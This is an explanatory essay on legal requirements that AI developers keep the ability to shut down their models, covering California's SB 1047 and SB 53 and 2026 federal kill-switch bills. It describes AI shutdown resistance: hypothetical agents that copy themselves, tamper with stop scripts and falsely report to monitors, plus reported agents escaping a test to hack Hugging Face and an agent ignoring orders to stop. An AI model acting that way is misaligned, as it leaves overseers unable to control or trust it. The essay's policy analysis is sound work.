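# Requirements that AI developers be able to shut down their models, and whether they depend on AI having goals

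## What a shutdown requirement asks for, and the two reasons given for it

A shutdown requirement obliges the developer of a powerful AI model to keep the ability to stop that model completely. The main example is *SB 1047*, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be capable of a "full shutdown". The governor vetoed it. In July 2026, two members of the US House introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill with the same central requirement.

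Supporters of such rules often give two reasons together. AI systems break, and somebody has to be able to stop them when they do. An AI system might also act against the people trying to stop it. Both reasons appear in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the federal bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Lieu warned of systems that could "even resist human intervention". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, complained that no law guarantees that a company can shut a system down "when it malfunctions". One rule, or one piece of engineering, may not deal with both problems, because a system that resists is more like an opponent than a broken tool.

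### What there is to switch off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer trains it by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of model weights, says that they capture what the model has learned. Whoever has the weights therefore has the model, for most purposes. But the weights are files, and they do nothing until a computer loads them and runs an input through them, a process called inference.

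The developer can load the same weights on many machines at once, in several data centres, and each loaded copy can serve many users. An AI agent also includes a program that acts on the model's output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt things ranging from escalators to AI, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only outputs a request, and a program with access to the account carries it out. Ten thousand agents may therefore be ten thousand running programs that all call a much smaller number of loaded copies of one model.

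Derivatives are models that people make from an existing one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then retrain the model for a new purpose, merge it with others, strip out its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tiers of access to AI, contrasts this with hosting, where the developer can limit the model's use, revoke access or discontinue it. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that nobody can recall weights after their release.

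The word "switch" is therefore misleading. Unlike a lathe, a hosted model has no single plug to pull. The German broadcaster DW explained in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that the switch would really mean disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Perez objects that the word makes stopping look purely mechanical, and like one decisive act after which the machine is off. When agents are halted at one site, their activity can continue at another, and even agents that have stopped leave behind tasks they have scheduled and instructions they have sent.

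A shutdown requirement can also target different activities. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish restrictions on training, inference and post-training, which is further training after a model's main run. They focus more on governments than on single firms. They note that once a dangerous model exists, restricting training matters less and inference becomes the activity to control.

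Still, a developer that keeps the weights to itself can halt a model quickly. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on June 12, 2026, ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and that Fable 5 was back in service worldwide on July 1. Anthropic halted the models by cutting off access to them, without having to destroy anything or persuade a model of anything.

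### Ability, duty and corrigibility

Talk of kill switches tends to run together an ability, an obligation and a trait of the model itself.

"Shutdown capability" here means a developer's standing technical and organisational means of stopping a model completely, whether or not the developer ever uses them. The organisational means matter because a developer can hardly respond to an incident by shutting down a model if it doesn't know the model is involved. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at hacking got out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

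Being able to shut down a model is different from making a halting commitment, which is a promise to stop or withhold training or deployment under stated conditions. A developer can have either without the other. A shutdown requirement doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a duty to maintain an ability. It need not specify when the developer must use that ability or who may order its use. In the June episode, Anthropic clearly could cut off access. By Perez's account, the company and the government disputed who should have the authority to demand this and what evidence should justify it.

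Corrigibility, finally, is a property of a system that accepts or assists correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the original, broad account in 2015. Thorstad summarizes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026): a corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later narrowed the problem to designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press, reasoning sensibly that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to invite its own shutdown.

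Corrigibility differs from shutdown capability because none of these definitions concerns the developer's servers. A firm that controls the hardware can stop a program that has no disposition to cooperate, which is how people have always stopped programs. A model can also comply with every request to stop while copies of it run on strangers' computers, where the developer has no way to make the request. Compliance can itself be dangerous. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's.

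### Ten thousand agents deleting files

To see how the two reasons differ, suppose a company sells a coding agent, and 10,000 instances of it are working in customers' accounts. After an update, the agents start mistaking folders of customers' own files for temporary folders they can clear. Each instance wipes one folder a minute, so customers lose 10,000 folders for every minute it takes to shut the agents down.

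The company's engineers stop serving the model to the agents, revoke the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agents' programs use to reach customers' storage, and end the programs. They need more than one of these steps because a program that already has a list of deletions can work through it without calling the model again. If each sweep misses one instance in a hundred because of dropped connections and overloaded machines, the first sweep leaves 100 instances running and the second leaves about one. Trying again is enough to stop the agents, though the company then spends a week restoring backups.

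In a second case, the deletions start in the same way, but notice of the shutdown appears in the agents' logs and some instances act on it. They copy their programs to customers' servers, alter the script that receives the stop command, and send the monitoring system a report that they have ended. Again 100 instances survive the first sweep, but this time because of these actions, so a second sweep by the same route may well leave 100 running while the monitoring system shows none.

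In both tellings, the customers lose the same files, and stopping the agents doesn't recover them. The company has the same reason to stop the agents and tries the same methods. Some of these methods work in either case. An agent program that has moved to a customer's server still needs a model to call, so cutting off inference disables it unless the model's weights moved with it. Perez makes the general point that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, and that this program is conventional software, which conventional measures will stop.

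A company can trust its controls and its information less when agents react to its attempts to stop them than when they merely make mistakes. Repeated attempts help against agents that merely make mistakes, and announcing those attempts does no harm. But an announcement also warns agents that react, and they may have produced a reassuring report from the monitoring system themselves. Perez therefore concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

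The contrast is less clear than the arithmetic suggests, because ordinary bugs can also make repeated sweeps fail. If all 100 remaining agents are behind one dead network link, the second sweep will miss all of them. But the attempt to stop the agents did not cause the link to fail.

### Malfunction and resistance, defined by behaviour

A malfunction here is harmful behaviour that does not change in response to attempts to stop it, although an attempt may still end the behaviour by ending the program. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by a system that is sensitive to an attempt to stop the system and makes that attempt less likely to succeed, whatever its cause and whether or not the system has a mind. In the second telling, the agents' deletions are still a malfunction, and their tampering is resistance. Nothing in the story requires the agents to want to survive. If the definition of resistance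 required this, we would need a theory of machine minds before we could answer any question about shutdown.

Sensitivity to the shutdown attempt matters most, and an engineer can test for it. If an instance overwrites the shutdown script, the engineer can run the same instance in the same situation with no shutdown coming. If it still overwrites the script, perhaps because it overwrites every script it finds, the damage is real but the behaviour is a malfunction. If it leaves the script alone, the original behaviour depended on the shutdown attempt.

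Researchers have built formal definitions of agency and intention on this sort of comparison. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. Similarly, under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent did. The paper concedes that such a definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems.

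That breadth also applies to shutdown resistance. Many servers run a watchdog, a few lines of code that restart any process that dies. If an engineer kills a misbehaving agent and the watchdog restarts it, the system as a whole has resisted shutdown, even though nobody thinks the watchdog wants anything. A narrower definition could exclude this case, but the engineer would still have to find a way to stop the agent.

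At the other edge are systems that ignore people, which can feel like defiance to the person being ignored. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, found an AI agent named OpenClaw mass-deleting her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her instant messages ordering it to stop, which had no effect. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the computer hosting the agent and, in her words, "killed all the processes on the host". An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), classes the episode as a malfunction. That looks right on the behavioural definition, because by these accounts the agent kept deleting email but did nothing to prevent her from shutting it down, and the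 shutdown worked. The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but this doesn't affect how the definition classifies the episode.

### Three senses of "agency-neutral"

A requirement is agency-neutral if it does not depend on whether AI systems have goals or minds. This label can be ambiguous because a requirement consists of a text, a reason for the text and a mechanism that satisfies it, and any of these can be neutral while the others are not.

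A requirement is neutral in wording if its text does not mention goals, which is the easiest kind of neutrality to check. The duty that the AI Kill Switch Act would create, to be able to stop inference and terminate users' access, meets this test, although the bill's list of emergencies includes a technology that pursues an unintended goal. A requirement is neutral in justification if the reason for it holds whether or not the AI is thought to have goals. An engineer who regards the 10,000 coding agents as faulty software and one who regards them as budding adversaries can both want the company to be able to stop them. Neutrality in sufficiency is more demanding, because the same shutdown mechanism must work in both cases. A latch that holds a door shut against the wind may not hold it against a burglar, even though the householder has good reason to want the door kept shut against both.

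People who agree that developers should be able to shut down their models are most likely to disagree about whether that ability is enough. In Thorstad's account of the debate, a natural objection to fears of an AI catastrophe is that people could shut a misbehaving system down, and the reply is that this may not be as easy as it appears. Thorstad thinks the published arguments for that reply need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Both sides can vote for a law that obliges developers to keep an off switch, but the objector would be voting for a remedy, while the person replying would be voting for a measure that may not work.

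Whether shutdown requirements depend on AI having goals is therefore three separate questions. The first is whether the laws and bills are written on the assumption that AI systems have goals. The second is whether the case for them would still hold if AI systems never did anything worse than fail. The third is whether a shutdown capability built to stop agents that make mistakes would also stop agents that react to being shut down.

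## What California's SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the California legislature had passed it by August 29. Only a few lines of the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), deal with shutdown. Most of the rest covers written safety plans, testing, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

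### What a developer had to be able to stop

The bill applied to "covered models", defined by the amount and cost of the computing power used to train them. Until 2027, a model would count if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would also count if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but not the dollar thresholds. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

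A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, as well as the operation of any covered model and all "covered model derivatives" that a developer controlled. Derivatives include unmodified copies, copies that someone has given new tools or stripped of safeguards, and copies combined with other software, as in an agent. Read literally, the definition includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or someone has also combined the copy with other software. The cost condition looks like a drafting mistake, because the June version of the bill didn't have it.

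The model has to stop operating, but the developer may keep the weights on disk. The definition also does not cover everything that a model has started. In the earlier example of the coding agents, the developer would have carried out a full shutdown even if some agents' programs were still working through their lists of deletions.

### Before training, and on whose conditions

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, exempted a developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. The Assembly committee's June amendments removed that exemption. The bill let the developer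 choose the shutdown method and set no specific time limit for "promptly".

The bill would also have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly damage the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Developers would still have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, and the provision did not forbid any shutdown. Its wording is slightly inconsistent with the definition of a full shutdown, because it refers to the risk from shutting down "particular" derivatives, while a full shutdown stops all of them. Perhaps the drafters expected developers to halt some copies before others.

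SB 1047 required each developer to describe in detail, in its written safety and security protocol, the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The bill itself did not specify when a developer must shut down a model. It had neither an outcome trigger (harm done, such as deaths or economic damage) nor a conduct trigger (something the system does, such as interfering with an instruction to stop).

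The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them set the conditions for doing so. It also obliged each developer to implement its protocol as written, so a developer that promised to halt a model under some condition would have had a legal duty to do so. Developers could have written narrow commitments, or loosened them later, provided that they published the change within 30 days. The state attorney general could have read the full protocol, and its quality would have counted in any dispute about whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

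The attorney general could have sought a fine against a developer with no working shutdown switch only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, a court could still have issued an injunction. Fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, which comes to $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's price threshold. Under earlier versions, courts could have ordered a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), but the final list of remedies includes neither.

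### The second switch, at the data centre

SB 1047 placed a separate shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing power. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", a set of tightly networked machines that can be used to train AI and can theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a covered model.

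When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that were training or running models under the customer's control. The bill called this a "full shutdown" too, although its definition of the term concerns models and their training and does not fit machines very well. The operator's duty was broader than the developer's in one respect, because it extended to any model the customer was running on those resources, covered or not. The developer might not notice a problem or might not want to stop, and this duty meant that someone else could also shut the model down.

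### Whether the wording depends on AI having goals

None of the shutdown provisions mentions goals, autonomy or resistance. The duty would have applied even to a model that everyone regarded as an inert text predictor, if it cost enough to train. The provisions refer to objectives only indirectly, through the bill's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, more or less autonomous, that can work out from its inputs what to output "for explicit or implicit objectives". This is standard wording, and even a spam filter has objectives in this sense. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis collects similar definitions from other bodies, including one in federal law that refers to "human-defined objectives".

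Autonomy plays a larger part in the definition of "critical harm", the kind of disaster that the bill as a whole was meant to prevent. It has four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
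- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, and whose conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The branch about crimes comes closest to treating a model as an agent, but it does not require the model to intend anything. Its test is whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it. The California Legislature's draft from early June specified a human "with the necessary mental state". The final text dropped those words, which makes it unclear how the test applies to malfunctions. Suppose the coding agents destroy $500 million worth of customers' files after mistaking them for temporary ones. A person who deleted the files on purpose would probably be committing a crime, but a person who made the same honest mistake might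 not be, and the final text doesn't settle which person a court should imagine.

This hardly matters for the off switch, because the duty to have one did not depend on any risk of critical harm. The bill used the definition in its rules on the safety protocol, limits on release and incident reporting. It required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm and involved, for instance, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or the "escape" of its weights. Critical failures of technical controls were also reportable, which would presumably cover the failure of a stop mechanism, whether the model disabled it or it simply broke.

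The bill's supporters in the legislature were less careful to stay neutral. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 2024 analysis with an open letter by current and former AI company employees, who warned that losing control of autonomous AI systems could end in human extinction. The committee then described the shutdown duty as concerning "rogue models". A year later, in *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next AI bill, the committee described the capability as one to use "if the model proved dangerous", which fits a defective product as well as a rogue one. Both descriptions were compatible with the clause because it did not state why the capability was required.

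### "Controlled by a developer"

The February version of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown much more broadly. A covered model had to stop, along with all copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". "A person" could mean the person doing the shutting down, or it could mean anybody. Under the second reading, a developer that had published its model's weights would have needed a way to stop copies on strangers' computers. The California Legislature did not change this definition in its April 16 amendments.

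Supporters of open-weight models objected that if the law required developers to be able to stop downloaded copies, it would in effect ban publishing weights, because developers that publish them could not comply. People who build on published models also worried that the models would come with a remote switch that could disable their work. The Assembly committee attributed this worry to "the open source community" and counted it among the misconceptions about the bill.

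The definition narrowed in stages. A June 5 amendment limited it to devices held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. The amendment also excluded models available under a standard licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which would cover a licence that anyone can accept by downloading the weights. Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed the three-part definition, but applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. Since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, downloaded copies were probably outside the duty already, though the text did not say so explicitly. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a list of the bill's versions, shows four more amended texts between June 20 and August 22. By the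 end of that process the limit applied to the model as well.

The committee replied to the open-source community that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would contain no unremovable kill switch. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* draws the same conclusion from the later definition, saying that developers need not be able to shut down other people's copies of a released model because they do not control those copies. The commentator thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, likewise told developers they must be able to shut down all copies under their control.

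This answers the objection that compliance was impossible, because nobody would have had to recall a file from a stranger's laptop. But the bill would still have restricted open-weight developers. They could not have released a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and this rule had no exception for derivatives that other people controlled. In weighing that risk, a developer would have had to consider that it could never take the model back. For published weights, the bill therefore relied on the decision made before release, not on a later shutdown.

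Because of this limit, developers did not have to be able to shut down copies of published or stolen weights, even though copies of published weights are the hardest to recover. For stolen weights, the bill required only that developers protect against unauthorised access and report a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Cluster operators had to be able to cut off a customer running someone else's model, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than running a copy takes.

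The bill's shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. That works well for a hosted model that merely malfunctions, because it stays where the developer put it. But a system that resisted shutdown by copying its weights to someone else's machines would create copies outside the developer's control, and therefore outside the duty. The bill required a report of an "escape" of weights under the same condition as a theft, so its drafters had thought of such an event, but they didn't require anyone to be able to shut down the escaped copies.

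The bill also did not define "controlled". A court would probably have looked at who owned or rented the machines a model ran on. If a model locked its developer out of the developer's own servers, one could argue that the developer no longer controlled it, but that reading would excuse the developer exactly when its shutdown capability had failed.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to the legislature's status page for *SB 1047*. The Assembly committee quoted his reasons in its 2025 analysis. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that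 it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

None of the quoted reasons directly concerns shutdown, but some bear on it. The shutdown duty used the same thresholds as the bill's other requirements, and being able to shut down the largest models doesn't protect against a dangerous small one. Newsom's point about context is weaker against the shutdown duty than against, say, the testing rules. A developer might sensibly run different tests on a model that writes advertisements and one that helps manage a power grid, but it would want to be able to turn off either. It would have reason to think harder about when to turn off the power grid model, but the bill's infrastructure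 clause already required that.

### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's approach. It required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but set no particular standard for what the protocols must contain.

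SB 53 at first had no shutdown provision. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to a committee amendment under which a developer's published protocol would include whether the developer could promptly shut down copies of models it owned and controlled. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer without that ability could comply by saying so. The bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about how a developer managed catastrophic risk, so a developer could not safely claim an ability it lacked. The committee limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control because, it said, open-weight models cannot be fully shut down "under any circumstance". The same objection had earlier forced SB 1047's drafters to rework their definition.

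Disclosure might still have some effect, because customers, insurers and journalists could ask why a company admits that it cannot stop its own product. But a company can tolerate the embarrassment, and without a test it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a claimed shutdown capability works. The July text is evidence of what Wiener was willing to accept after the veto, but it is a committee amendment and doesn't settle what the law finally requires, because a bill can change again before the governor signs it.

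The July text of SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 had, but it was more explicit about conduct that could defeat a shutdown. Its list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "evade the control of its large developer or user". The incidents developers were to report included a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

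The committee's analysis was inconsistent about what kind of problem loss of control was. It followed the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, in listing loss of control among the "malfunction risks", next to bias and false statements. A few pages later, it reported experiments in which models tried to avoid being replaced, and introduced them as evidence of something "beyond malfunctions".

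## Later bills, laws and company commitments

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Like SB 1047, it would require developers to maintain a shutdown capability, but it would also let the federal government order them to use it. SB 1047 left each developer to write its own conditions for a shutdown, whereas the government needs a legal test for when it may order one. Assumptions about AI having goals enter the bill through the wording of that test.

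### Four abilities

The bill would not impose the duty directly. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to impose it by rule within 90 days of enactment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, that rule must require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference of the technology
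- terminate users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the technology down

None of these mentions goals.

The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first. One plausible answer is that it covers agents. The draft's definition of an AI system includes any software or tool that operates autonomously by using AI, which may cover the programs that carry out a model's requests. If so, the company in the coding-agent example would have to cut off the model and also end the agents' programs, which SB 1047 did not require. Unlike SB 1047, which expressly covered training, the federal draft never mentions stopping a training run.

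The draft also lacks SB 1047's limit to models that a developer controls. A company that only publishes weights is probably exempt, because the draft covers only companies that offer their technology through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. But some companies both host a model and publish its weights. They would have to be able to shut down "such technology", and one could read that phrase, like the first version of SB 1047, as including copies on other people's computers. The Secretary might settle this by rule, since the draft requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year and to consider how developers make weights available.

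Two thresholds limit the bill to large companies. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The revenue test would exempt the newest models if the bill's phrase "such technology" means one particular model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The drafters more likely meant a company's whole line of AI products, though they did not specify this.

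Rep. Ted Lieu's description of the bill goes somewhat further than its text. His office says that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems and that the act would establish a graduated response, but the draft only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures. These include slowing inference, cutting a system's computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to comply with the rule for three months before seeing official guidance.

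### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident and could demand any of the four actions. The company would carry out the order, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, the Turkish news service Anadolu Agency reported when Lieu introduced the bill.

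The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what to expect, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, inspections or other forensic work. Keeping the weights would allow the company to restart the model if the order turned out to be a mistake, and allow investigators to study what went wrong.

A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

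Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with revenue just at the $500 million threshold would owe that entire amount in 25 days. The lower rate may matter more for the shutdown capability itself, because Homeland Security could fine a company with no working switch before anything had gone wrong, which California's attorney general could not do under SB 1047. The company could escape liability for a minor violation or technical defect by correcting it within 30 days. The draft does not require companies to test their switches in advance. Officials must verify compliance after an emergency order, but before one they would have to open an investigation to find out whether a switch works.

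### What counts as an incident

The draft lists four kinds of covered incident, which companies would have to report within 15 days of becoming aware of them. One kind is defined by its outcome. It covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The other three are defined by the conduct itself and apply whether or not anyone is hurt. The four definitions would apply to the two versions of the coding-agent example roughly as follows, assuming the company is large enough to be covered.

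| Covered incident | Type | Agents that delete files by mistake | Agents that also tamper with the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Outcome | Only once losses reach $100 million | Only once losses reach $100 million |
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | Conduct | No | Yes, when they alter the script that receives the command |
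| The technology concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Conduct | No | Yes, when they falsely report that they have ended |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues an unintended goal | Conduct | Doubtful | Probably |

The government could therefore act against the tampering agents at once, but it might have to wait for $100 million in losses before it could stop the mistaken ones. The required shutdown ability is worded neutrally, but the authority to order its use is mostly worded in terms that suit an agent. Its three conduct triggers refer to sabotage, concealing an intention and pursuing a goal.

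The draft's interference trigger does not specify who or what must do the interfering. An employee who cut a cable to keep a profitable model running would set it off, and a network fault that blocked the command might too, if "interference" can be accidental. The concealment trigger, by contrast, applies only if the technology itself does the concealing.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "goal", which the draft does not define. Its examples of a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues an unintended goal, are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If "goal" is read loosely enough that a spam filter has goals, almost any malfunction pursues an unintended one, and the Secretary could ignore the $100 million threshold. If the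 word means something more, the Secretary would have to establish that a model has goals before shutting it down, and a company's lawyers could argue about whether it has a mind while the model kept running elsewhere. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Courtney Rozen of Reuters (2026) avoided the word and described the scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That wording covers ordinary malfunctions and would make a clearer law.

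There is a reasonable case for treating the two problems differently. When a system interferes with attempts to stop it, each delay may leave the company with fewer working controls, so it makes sense to act before anybody is hurt. A company also usually wants to stop its own product from breaking things, but not always, since a malfunction can harm outsiders while customers keep paying. In that case, the government would have to wait for the tenth death. Officials can act on concealment before anyone dies, but they have to prove it, whereas they only have to count deaths.

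### Tests and unreleased models

An incident is covered only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exemption of this kind is necessary because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and they would do this less if they had to report each success as an emergency. But the Hugging Face intrusion, which the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill, began inside one of OpenAI's evaluations. Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats this as an open question.

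The draft's definitions don't settle whether the testing exemption covers the intrusion. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that break into another company over the open internet have left that environment. So Homeland Security could argue that the intrusion was no longer red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. A better exemption would cover only behaviour that stays within the test's boundaries.

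The second hard case is a model that its developer has not offered to anyone. Two models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced prototype OpenAI was still testing internally. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude the prototype. That is the natural reading, but the draft allows another. The condition about third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing power. Once a company qualifies because of the models it sells, it must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an expensive unreleased model. On either reading, a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally, with no other AI business, would have no obligations under the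 bill.

This gap is serious if the worry is that a model will resist shutdown, because developers run their most capable models internally before releasing them, often giving them broad access to the company's code and machines. It matters less for ordinary malfunctions, which tend to do the most damage when a product has many users.

The dates help explain why the bill fits its best-known example so poorly. The draft that Lieu published is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anadolu Agency calls OpenAI's disclosure the immediate catalyst for the bill. The disclosure may explain the bill's timing and publicity, but the drafters had written the exemption for testing at least eight days earlier. They apparently kept the exemption, since Broadband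 Breakfast was still quoting it in late November.

### Who holds the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a version without government orders. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that his AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch that companies control. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the switches as mechanisms for AI companies to slow or halt their own agents if problems arise. Like SB 1047, the bill would require companies to have this ability but let them decide when to use it, so the government would not have to decide what counts as an unintended goal. Kennedy argued for the bill by warning that models which improve themselves could, at worst, end up beyond effective human control, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

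On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

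Paul's objection has some merit against a rule covering all AI, but thresholds can address most of it. Under Lieu's bill, a company whose prescription software calls another company's large model would be covered only if it earned $500 million a year from the technology. The doctor would still lose the tool if the model's developer shut the model down, but that is a reason to plan for backups and only a weak reason to let the developer go without a switch.

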